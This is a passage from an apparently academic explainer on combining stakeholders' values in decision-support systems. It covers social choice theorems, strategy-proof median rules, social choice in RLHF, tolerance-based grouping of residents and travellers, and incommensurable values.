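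In the village, the principle gives no guidance on reasons. Stakeholder 1's and Stakeholder 2's value systems both have a divergence of 0. So does an invented system that weights both values equally and rates A at 0.90 and B at 0.28 under each. The decision-support system could present any of the three as the consensus. This does no harm if the stakeholders only want to know which option to build. If they want to know why, the system should report that they support A for different reasons and state both.

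The choice also matters when someone proposes another option, even though both sets of weights were part of a perfect consensus on A and B. Suppose both stakeholders rate option C at 1 for self-determination and 0 for nature. C scores 0.90 and ties with A under stakeholder 1's weights, but scores 0.10 and comes last under stakeholder 2's.

Comparing more options would reveal such differences, but every stakeholder's interpretations must cover every option, and Abia and colleagues warn that the calculation grows with the number of options. That number can be very large in participatory budgeting, where each resident's value system leads to a set of funded proposals. Twenty proposals can form more than a million sets, although the budget rules many of them out. Abia and colleagues suggest using a sample when there are too many options, which gives only an approximation. Whoever draws the sample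 then influences the consensus, because the system doesn't account for disagreement over options it never compared. For open-ended uses, where nobody knows the options in advance, Abia Alonso recommends combining the weights directly.

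## What do the theorems of social choice rule out?

Social choice theory studies how to derive a collective decision from individual preferences. Its best-known theorems list properties that a fair method should have and prove that no method can have them all. They also apply to methods that nobody has invented yet, so they show which faults in combined value systems a better formula could and could not repair.

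Majority voting is an obvious alternative to averaging. Suppose three stakeholders rank three values as follows:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Freedom | Cost |
| 2 | Freedom | Cost | Safety |
| 3 | Cost | Safety | Freedom |

Stakeholders 1 and 3 put safety above freedom, 1 and 2 put freedom above cost, and 2 and 3 put cost above safety. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no value ranks first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

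A system could compare two values, drop the loser and compare the winner with the third, but the order of the comparisons would decide the result. If it starts with safety and freedom, cost wins. If it starts with freedom and cost, safety wins, and if it starts with cost and safety, freedom wins. The distance formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues doesn't help either. Each value has one first, one second and one third place, so all three tie for every p from 1 to infinity.

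### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
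- **Unanimity (weak Pareto):** if everyone prefers one item to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two items depends only on how individuals order those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.

If there are at least three items to rank, no rule meets all five conditions.

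One proof uses decisive groups, whose members always get their way when they agree. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. The first part has stakeholder 1's ranking from the table, the second part has stakeholder 2's, and everyone outside the group has stakeholder 3's. Both parts prefer freedom to cost, so the collective ranking must put freedom above cost. If it also puts safety above cost, the first part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers cost to safety. Otherwise, cost is at least level with safety, so freedom is above safety, and the second part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers safety to freedom.

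Whichever part prevailed on one pair can prevail on every pair. Suppose the first part prevailed on safety and cost. Suppose also that its members rank safety first, cost second and freedom third, while everyone else puts cost first. The collective ranking puts safety above cost because the first part prevails, and cost above freedom because everyone agrees. It must therefore put safety above freedom, however the others order those two. By independence, this holds wherever anyone ranks cost, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Repeatedly dividing the decisive group eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

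### Rankings of values and rankings of options

The theorem applies when a system combines people's rankings of values into one. For complete rankings, the distance formula with p = 2 orders values by their average position. This gives the same result as the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place, and it violates independence.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with values in place of candidates, shows the effect. Person 1 ranks safety, freedom, cost and nature in that order, while persons 2 and 3 rank freedom, safety, cost and nature. Freedom leads with an average position of 1.33, against 1.67 for safety. If person 1 moves freedom to last place, its average becomes 2 and safety leads, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two matters more. Deleting cost and nature then puts freedom back in the lead. Including the values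 that researchers left out of the Dutch energy consultation might likewise have changed the order of the rest.

The theorem applies when a system ranks options using only each stakeholder's ordering of them. A full value system contains more than an ordering. A system that adds up stakeholders' final scores produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, but it has to treat one person's points as comparable with another's.

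Some researchers also apply the theorem within a single person, with values in place of voters. In 1954 Kenneth May used this idea to explain why people's preferences sometimes run in a circle. When comparing two options, they may prefer whichever is better under more criteria. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank the same options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values needn't handle every combination of rankings. Her objection is weaker for a system with many stakeholders, because if they interpret safety differently, they will rank the same options differently on safety.

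Unrestricted domain is also unnecessary when the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With such single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority preferences never form a cycle. Safety, freedom and cost have no such natural order, though some evidence from deliberative polls suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

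### Comparing how much people care

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include numerical utilities. As Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the impossibility remains if those utilities can't be compared between people. It disappears once a rule can use such comparisons, even if they show only who is worse off than whom.

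Suppose the three stakeholders in the circle also rate how much each value matters to them, from 0 to 10:

| Stakeholder | Safety | Freedom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |

Freedom now wins if a point means the same for everyone. If each of stakeholder 3's points stood for twice as much concern as anyone else's, cost would win with 23, and safety and freedom would have 18 each. We can't tell from the ratings which assumption is right.

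But the system doesn't need an exact exchange rate. In this example, freedom wins as long as nobody's points are worth at least 1.5 times as much as anyone else's. Sen calls this partial comparability. He points out that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't measure everyone's utility on one scale.

A shared vocabulary of grades can also be enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade options as good, acceptable or poor, ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. But if people differ widely in what they call "good", a closely related impossibility result applies.

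The data that systems usually collect contain little information about how strongly people hold their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations choosing between two options. In one, everyone is indifferent, and in the other, two equal camps have strong, opposite preferences. If each person makes a single comparison, each option wins half the time in both populations. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. But the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a unit of utility affects everyone's choices equally, so it presupposes that utility can be compared between people.

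Sen also prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, rather than how they feel. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so a system that compared feelings would underestimate their deprivation. For an energy plan, a system could compare noise, bills and access to heating. These are easier to observe than feelings, but somebody still has to decide how much noise a lower bill is worth.

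### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group (Pareto indifference).

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Because of Pareto indifference, the group's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two prospects, and the group's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for them. A formula that always preserves such averages must have this form.

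If we treat stakeholders' scores as utilities, the theorem supports adding their final scores rather than averaging their weights and ratings separately. In the village example, adding the scores selects the wind farm, which both stakeholders wanted. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each stakeholder's score should get, so the system still needs Sen's comparisons to set those weights.

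The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. To apply his argument to organ allocation, suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the kidney to one of them, but an equally weighted sum gives both procedures the same score. Someone who cares about fair chances can therefore reject the idea that a group should rank prospects by expected utility.

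Harsanyi's argument also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, which fails when stakeholders disagree about facts as well as values. Suppose a plan gives stakeholder 1 one unit of utility if energy prices rise, and gives stakeholder 2 one unit if they fall. Each is 90 per cent sure that prices will move in their favour, so each is indifferent between the plan and a guarantee of 0.9 units each. By Pareto indifference, the group should be indifferent too. But with equal weights, the plan is worth 1 unit in total whether prices rise or fall, and the guarantees are worth 1.8, so no probability the adviser could adopt would make the two totals equal.

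Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns the same conflict. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity is a reason to give up the Pareto premise in such cases. A practical response is to separate forecasts from utilities and show stakeholders where their forecasts differ.

### When people misreport their values

These results assume that people report their rankings truthfully. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if a rule chooses one winner from people's rankings, accepts any ranking, and allows at least three options to win, then either one person is a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Person 1 in the Borda example could have moved freedom to last place for this reason. Borda reportedly told critics who raised this problem that his method was for honest people.

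The theorem has an exception when preferences are more limited. In 1980 Hervé Moulin studied how people with single-peaked preferences choose a single number. If the group adopts the median of the numbers people report, nobody can gain by lying. Moulin also identified the other rules with this property. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the ones that are continuous and treat everyone alike as medians of the real reports and a set of fixed "phantom" reports.

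Suppose five people's ideal weights for a value are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and each wants the group's weight to be as close as possible to their own.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Misreport | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.46 | The fourth person reports 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Median (p = 1) | 0.40 | The fourth person reports 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint of the extremes (p = infinity) | 0.55 | The first person reports 0 | 0.45 |

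Under the mean, the fourth person gets exactly the weight they want. Under the median, they can't raise the result, and a report below 0.4 would move it further from the weight they want. The midpoint is the easiest to manipulate. If the fifth person responded to the first by reporting 1, the result would be 0.5 regardless of what anyone actually valued.

If the system used the mean and everyone exaggerated as far as it helped them, the fourth and fifth people would report 1 and the others 0. The mean would be 0.4, which happens to equal the median here, and nobody could gain by changing their report. But a system that published these reports as people's values would be badly wrong about all five.

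Whether the median stops people from gaining by misreporting their ideals depends on how the software handles an even number of people. With ideals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it might return 0.5, halfway between the two middle reports. The person whose ideal is 0.4 could then report 0.2 and bring the result down to 0.4. Always choosing the lower of the two middle reports would prevent this, although it favours people who want less weight for that value.

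### Weights that must add up to 1

Moulin's result covers one number, but a value system has several weights with a fixed total. Suppose three people have these ideals:

| Person | Safety | Freedom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The medians add up to 0.8, so a system might divide each by 0.8 to get 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Person 1 can exploit this by reporting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The median for freedom falls to 0.3, and the rescaled weights become about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. Their total distance from person 1's ideal falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Person 1 has raised the weight of safety without changing its median by reporting less for freedom.

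Freeman and colleagues solve this problem by adding phantom reports and moving them upwards together until the medians add up to 1. They prove that nobody can gain by lying if people care only about the total distance between the group's weights and their own. One version chooses the weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports and breaks ties in favour of the most even weights. It gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the example. Apart from the tie-breaking, this version is the same as Abia Alonso's method of combining weights with p = 1.

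That version favours majorities. If 100 people want to give all the weight to safety and 99 want to give it all to freedom, safety gets all of it. Another version would give safety about half, in proportion to its support, but it sometimes chooses weights that could be changed to suit some people better and nobody worse. Freeman and colleagues prove that no rule of this type avoids both faults.

The assumption about distance is strong. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), the protection fails if people's preferences are merely single-peaked. Stakeholders may also care more about which option wins than about the numbers in the value system. Suppose three people rate a wind farm 0, 0.5 and 1 for nature, but the first wants it because it serves self-determination. This person can report 1 instead of 0, which raises the median rating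 from 0.5 to 1 and helps the wind farm win.

A rule that people can manipulate may still work if few of them try. In experiments mentioned in the 2022 paper, people often answered sincerely under a rescaled median, even though lying could have helped them. Organised groups with a lot at stake may behave differently.

### Social choice in AI alignment

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns a score that predicts their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers with high scores. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that this method already combines conflicting preferences, but in a way that is hard to inspect. They want developers to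 decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes and which rule combines it. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch more factual errors and win wider acceptance.

One proposal is to have a jury rank the answers to each question and to combine the rankings with an explicit rule before training. Another is to predict how a representative sample of stakeholders would rate each answer and combine the predictions. Both would make the combining rule visible, but the second would depend on how well a model can predict people's opinions.

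Because of Arrow's theorem, no voting rule is ideal, but developers still have to choose one. Conitzer and colleagues don't recommend a single rule, and their example shows how much the choice matters. Of 23 voters, 4 rank three options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count chooses C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, chooses A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and ranked pairs breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A over B, so it chooses B.

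The usual training method already contains a choice of voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the method ranks answers by their Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) refers to "the hidden ballot in the loss function". One weakness of the Borda count is that adding near-copies of an option can change the result, so a wind farm may rank differently if an adviser lists three versions of it instead of one.

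In practice, the program must calculate its scores from a limited set of features, and it can then violate even unanimity by ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and fitting the others well may require getting a unanimous one wrong.

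A 2025 theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang sets a lower limit on the welfare that can be lost in the worst case when people are asked only for comparisons. They measure this loss by dividing the highest achievable welfare by the welfare a rule delivers. When each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about half of η, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the usual training method has a worst-case ratio of at least about η. Maximal lotteries, which choose at random with calculated probabilities, reach the lower limit. In the circle of safety, freedom and cost, such a lottery would give each value a one-third chance. Choosing at random suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times better than a hospital that has to decide once.

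Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a system making many two-way choices can be designed so that people gain nothing by misreporting their weights. People report their weights, the system works out which side each person would take on every question, and a vote settles each question separately. Exaggerating a weight doesn't help because the votes count only which side each person takes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because each question has only two answers and people's utilities add up across questions.

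Their method is guaranteed to respect unanimity only when everyone has identical preferences. Suppose there are three proposals, and each of three people gains 1 from two of them and loses 3 from the third, with a different person losing each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with −1, so all three would have preferred to reject every proposal.

Ignoring the intensity of preferences can also reduce total welfare. If nine people gain 1 each from a proposal and a tenth loses 100, a majority vote approves it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen person decide, has no upper limit on how much welfare it can lose relative to the best choice. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, however, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength, so the loss was limited.

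Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. In data from 2,387 people who compared language-model answers, the floor protected those who would otherwise have been harmed, though it lowered average welfare somewhat. The method gives extra weight to anyone who would fall below the floor, which could reward people for exaggerating their losses. The proof of honest reporting doesn't cover this method.

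## Should the system give one recommendation or several?

When stakeholders' values conflict, a decision-support system can give several recommendations and state whose values support each, instead of computing one ranking for everyone. This makes sense when stakeholders fall into groups that agree among themselves but not with each other. It also makes sense when even a single person can't rank two options because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

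### Groups that form within people's tolerances

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues designed a method that lets groups form instead of combining everyone's values into one consensus. Each stakeholder supplies a value system and two tolerances, which set how far a group's ratings and weights may be from the stakeholder's own before the stakeholder rejects them. A program represents each stakeholder as an agent and links two agents if their ratings differ by less than either agent's rating tolerance and their weights differ by less than either agent's weight tolerance.

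The program measures the distance between two people's ratings by squaring the difference in each cell of the table, adding the squares and taking the square root. Among the four friends choosing between a car and car sharing, the ratings of friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, those of friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart, and friend 2's are 8.1 from both friend 1's and friend 4's. The ratings of friends 1 and 4 are 14.7 apart.

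Linked agents, called neighbours, then adjust their ratings in small steps:

*new rating = current rating + ε × (sum of neighbour's rating − own current rating, over all neighbours) + α × (slope of own utility)*

The term with ε moves an agent's rating towards its neighbours' ratings. The term with α pulls it back towards its original value, and pulls harder under values the stakeholder weights more heavily. ε is a small constant, while α shrinks over time so that the members of a group end up with the same ratings. If a step would take a rating off the scale, the program uses the nearest permitted number instead. The weights change in the same way, and after every step the program checks which agents should be linked.

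Suppose only friends 3 and 4 are linked and ε is 0.2. Friend 3 rates the car's safety 3 and friend 4 rates it 1. After one step their ratings are 2.6 and 1.4, and after many steps both are about 1.85. The result is closer to friend 4's original rating because friend 4 gives safety more weight. In general, each connected group converges on the ratings and weights that maximise the sum of its members' utilities.

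The table shows which groups form if all four friends have the same tolerance for ratings and a tolerance of 0.5 for weights.

| Tolerance for ratings | Groups |
|---|---|
| 5 | Friend 1; friend 2; friends 3 and 4 |
| 7 | Friend 1; friends 2, 3 and 4 |
| 8.2 | All four friends |

With a tolerance of 7, friends 2 and 4 join the same group although they are 8.1 apart, because friend 3 links them. Such chains can lead people into agreements that their own tolerance should have ruled out. With a tolerance of 8.2, friend 1 joins the others through friend 2, but the group's final ratings lie 8.6 from friend 1's own. Those final ratings favour car sharing under every value, whereas friend 1 rated the car higher under every value.

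This can happen because the program compares the agents' current ratings with each other rather than with their original ratings. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within every member's tolerance, but the linking rule doesn't enforce that definition. A system could add a final check and release anyone whose original value system is too far from the group's.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also present the tolerances as a way to achieve minimal decision divergence, the principle that a consensus should rank options much as its members do. But a tolerance limits the distance between value systems, and even a short distance can change a decision. Friend 2 prefers sharing, but would prefer the car if the weight they give to power rose from 0.2 to just over a third, a distance of only about 0.17 in the measure used for weights.

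### Eight groups in the energy consultation

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the value systems of 876 residents who took part in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Because nobody had asked the residents about their tolerances, the researchers gave everyone the same tolerance, which they set at the first quartile, median, third quartile or maximum of the distances between all pairs of residents.

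| Tolerance | Number of groups | Average distance between members' ratings | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

Since the residents' ratings are all ones and zeros, a distance of 2.47 corresponds to a difference in about six of the 30 cells.

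The researchers preferred the median because it produced far fewer groups than the first quartile while giving residents nearly the same range of utilities. They then ranked the six options for each of the eight groups with TOPSIS, a standard technique that favours options close to an ideal one and far from the worst imaginable one.

| Group | Best option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents do it themselves | Large-scale generation in a few places |
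| 2 | The market decides | Municipality leads; residents do it themselves |
| 3 | Become a major energy supplier | The other options except storage, all tied |
| 4 | Municipality leads; large-scale generation; storage; major supplier | Residents do it themselves |
| 5 | Municipality leads; residents do it themselves | The market decides |
| 6 | Large-scale generation; storage | Become a major energy supplier |
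| 7 | The market decides | Municipality leads; large-scale generation; storage |
| 8 | Become a major energy supplier | Residents do it themselves |

A single consensus would hide conflicts between the groups. Each of the six options ranks first or joint first in at least one group and last or joint last in another. For example, becoming a major energy supplier is the best option for group 3 and the worst for group 6.

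But the number eight reflects the researchers' choice of tolerances rather than a finding about the residents. They set both tolerances at the median, so at least half of all pairs started too far apart to link directly, because half fail the test for ratings and others can fail the test for weights. The paper also does not give the sizes of the eight groups. At the smallest tolerance, one large group formed alongside many much smaller ones, often of one person. If the eight groups were similarly uneven, the municipality would have one widely shared ranking and a few unusual ones, which calls for a different response than eight groups of equal size.

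The groups gave most residents higher utility than a single consensus did. Some improvement is automatic, because putting each resident in a separate group would let every group adopt its member's value system unchanged. Everyone would then have the highest possible utility, zero, but the municipality would have 876 recommendations. The comparison also uses the utility formula that the new method maximises, whereas the earlier methods minimise other distances.

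Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could use the groups to propose different policies in different areas if each group's members live close together, but they haven't tested whether the members do. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing or electoral campaigns. Residents who answered a consultation on energy policy might not welcome that use.

The method could protect privacy better than one that stores everyone's values on a central server, because agents exchange information only with their neighbours. The experiments didn't test this, since every agent could see every other agent at each step.

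### Two groups of European countries

The same method split 36 countries in the European Values Study into two groups when the researchers set the tolerance at the median. A mainly Eastern European group, which also included Italy and Portugal, gave more weight to religiosity, while a mainly Western European group gave more weight to permissiveness. The table shows the ratings each group agreed on, on a scale from −1 to 1.

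| Group | Same-sex parenthood under religiosity | Same-sex parenthood under permissiveness | Divorce under religiosity | Divorce under permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More religious | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| More permissive | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assign these ratings the other way round and conclude that the more religious group rates both actions higher. The survey data contradict this. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) lists the ratings of 34 countries. In countries where most respondents consider religion important, the average rating of same-sex parenthood under religiosity is −0.51, compared with 0.06 in the others. For divorce under permissiveness, the averages are 0.10 and 0.53 respectively. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels, and the table above corrects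 them. If a system swapped the labels when giving each group its own advice, both groups would get the wrong advice.

With the labels corrected, both groups rate divorce above same-sex parenthood under both values, which is more agreement than their names suggest. They differ mainly on whether to rate the actions positively or negatively, so separate recommendations would matter for deciding whether to permit each action but not for ranking the two.

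### Learning the groups from people's choices

A system can also look for groups without asking anyone for ratings or weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 388 Swiss rail travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the travellers' choices were guided by the values of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

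Their algorithm starts with a set of groups, each with its own weights for the three values. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better, and repeats both steps. At the same time, it learns what the values mean, that is, how each feature of a route affects the route's score under each value. These meanings are the same for everyone, so the groups differ only in their priorities.

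Two measures help determine how many groups to use. Representativeness is the average share of a traveller's choices that their group's value system predicts. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly identical. The researchers divide conciseness by the share of choices that the value systems fail to predict, and look for a high ratio.

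One value system for everyone predicted 80.7 per cent of choices and gave comfort a weight of 0.99. Three groups predicted 84.5 per cent:

| Main priority | Approximate number of travellers | Weight of that value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% |

The algorithm had no information about who the travellers were, but the groups it found differ in plausible ways. People on business trips made up 23 per cent of the time group, compared with 9 per cent of all travellers. People on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group, compared with 8 per cent overall. The time group also had the highest average income and the cost group the lowest. These differences are better evidence that the groups exist than a rise in the share of choices predicted correctly, since adding groups tends to raise that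 share anyway.

The "comfort" group is harder to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of comparisons where neither route was better on both counts, the algorithm could assign any comfort scores. They suspect that it assigned scores that fit the travellers' choices, which would account for the weight of 0.99 in the model with one group. Some of the 262 travellers may therefore care about something other than comfort.

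The number of groups again depended on the researchers, because the algorithm always used as many as they allowed, up to 12. Their ratio was highest with two groups, which predicted 81.5 per cent of choices, but they preferred three because the improvement over a single value system was clearer.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. People compare two courses of action, overall and under each value, and the algorithm learns a value system and a matching rule of behaviour for each group. The paper tests the algorithm in artificial environments. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, and the paper gives medicine as an example of a field where they do. The discussions at Hospital del Mar cast doubt on that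 example, because three doctors who all ranked justice first could not produce clear rules for what it requires.

### Showing each group's ranking separately

Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis starts from groups that people already recognise, such as residents, businesses and public authorities. Cathy Macharis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel developed it, and planners have used it mainly for transport projects. Each group chooses its own criteria and weights. Analysts score every option by each group's criteria and show the rankings side by side, usually as one line per group on a chart. The chart shows which options divide the groups, and the criteria behind each line show what planners would have to change to make an option acceptable.

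Keeping the rankings separate prevents the reversal in the village example, where two stakeholders both preferred the wind farm but their averaged values favoured the solar park. The system applies each stakeholder's weights only to that stakeholder's own ratings, so the wind farm comes first in both rankings and the village needs only one recommendation.

The method leaves disagreements within groups unresolved. If "residents" include people who would live beside the turbines and people who would only see lower bills, someone has to combine their values before drawing the residents' line, which raises all the problems of a single consensus on a smaller scale. The chart can also give a business association with ten members a line as prominent as the one for 10,000 residents. Learning groups from data avoids relying on official categories, but a learned group has no spokesperson to confirm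 that the ranking is right or negotiate for the group.

### When one person can't rank the options

Dividing people into groups doesn't help a resident who cares about both nature and self-determination and can't decide between two energy plans. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values such as liberty and equality are often incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. When they conflict, any choice may sacrifice something important. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) takes Berlin's argument to show that AI developers can't find the correct weights for human values because none exist.

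The main objection is that people compare such values all the time. Nearly everyone would accept a trivial loss of convenience to prevent a great injustice, even without a unit for measuring both. The lack of a common scale therefore doesn't show that two options can't be compared. The doctors who always put justice above autonomy could rank treatments without deciding how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Spizzirri concludes from Berlin's argument that no complete ordering of outcomes can represent human values, but this follows only if comparison fails in some cases.

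The small-improvement argument is meant to identify such cases. Suppose a resident has to choose between a wind farm that lowers energy bills and an unspoilt view, and thinks neither is better. The developer then offers to lower the bills by another 10 euros a year. The improved wind farm is clearly better than the original. If the original were exactly as good as the view, the improved one would be better than the view. But many people would still be unable to decide, which suggests that the original wind farm and the view were not equally good.

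Critics reply that the resident may not know which option is better. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a coin to one of them, even though each suitcase has an exact weight. The philosopher John Broome suggested another explanation in 1997, that "better than" is vague, like "bald". On his view, it may be indeterminate whether the wind farm is better.

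These explanations call for different advice. A person who lacks knowledge may need a visit to an existing wind farm or a better forecast of the bills. If there is no fact to discover, more information of that kind won't help. In both cases, a system should not treat the options as tied, because the extra 10 euros would then be enough for it to recommend the wind farm.

Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than a very bad composer, and a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that composer to Mozart. According to Chang, such a small improvement can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If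 neither is more creative, and slightly improving one wouldn't make him the more creative, they are on a par.

This argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Critics of parity say that comparability may likewise fade gradually along the series of composers. Others, including Joshua Gert, accept Chang's cases but explain them without a new relation. They hold that two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either.

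Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options can appear irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences, because the person may choose differently when the same question comes up again. In their model, the machine can act, do nothing or defer to the human. A machine that is overconfident about what the person wants has less reason to defer if it models the person as irrational. A system that treats incomparability as error could therefore stop consulting someone when it should continue to do so.

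### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should use partially ordered objectives. Such a system can find that one outcome is better than another, that the two are equally good, or that it can't rank them. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility, and may have no acceptable formula for doing so.

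Eckersley's argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that several attractive principles contradict each other. One version uses four:

- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making existing people happier while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.
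- If an unequal population contains enough people at the bottom, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if everyone in it is only slightly above the bottom.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally happy and happier than anyone in the other, the first is better.

If we make the members of the very happy population slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, the outcome is no worse by the second principle. We can then make everyone equal at a level that is still barely worth living, which is acceptable under the third principle, and raise everyone slightly, which is an improvement by the fourth. The final population must therefore be better than the original. But its members' lives are still barely worth living, so by the first principle the original is at least as good, which is a contradiction.

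A system can avoid the contradiction by leaving some comparisons open, but Eckersley proves that it must leave more than one open. In the previous section's example, majorities put safety above freedom, freedom above cost, and cost above safety. If a system accepts the first two preferences, it must rank safety above cost, which contradicts the third. To avoid contradicting any of them, it has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

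Eckersley also considers systems that give a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any definite ranking must break at least one step in a circle of *n* steps, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. With three steps, a system can minimize the highest of these probabilities by dividing its confidence equally among three rankings that each break a different step, which gives each principle a one-third chance of being violated.

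Some philosophers would give up one of the principles instead. Michael Huemer has defended the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a very happy one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into powerful systems while experts and the public still disagree about it. This is a convincing reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the outcomes themselves are incomparable. The theorem also doesn't identify which comparisons a system should leave open, and a system that left too many open would give no useful advice.

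### Four options and a range of weights

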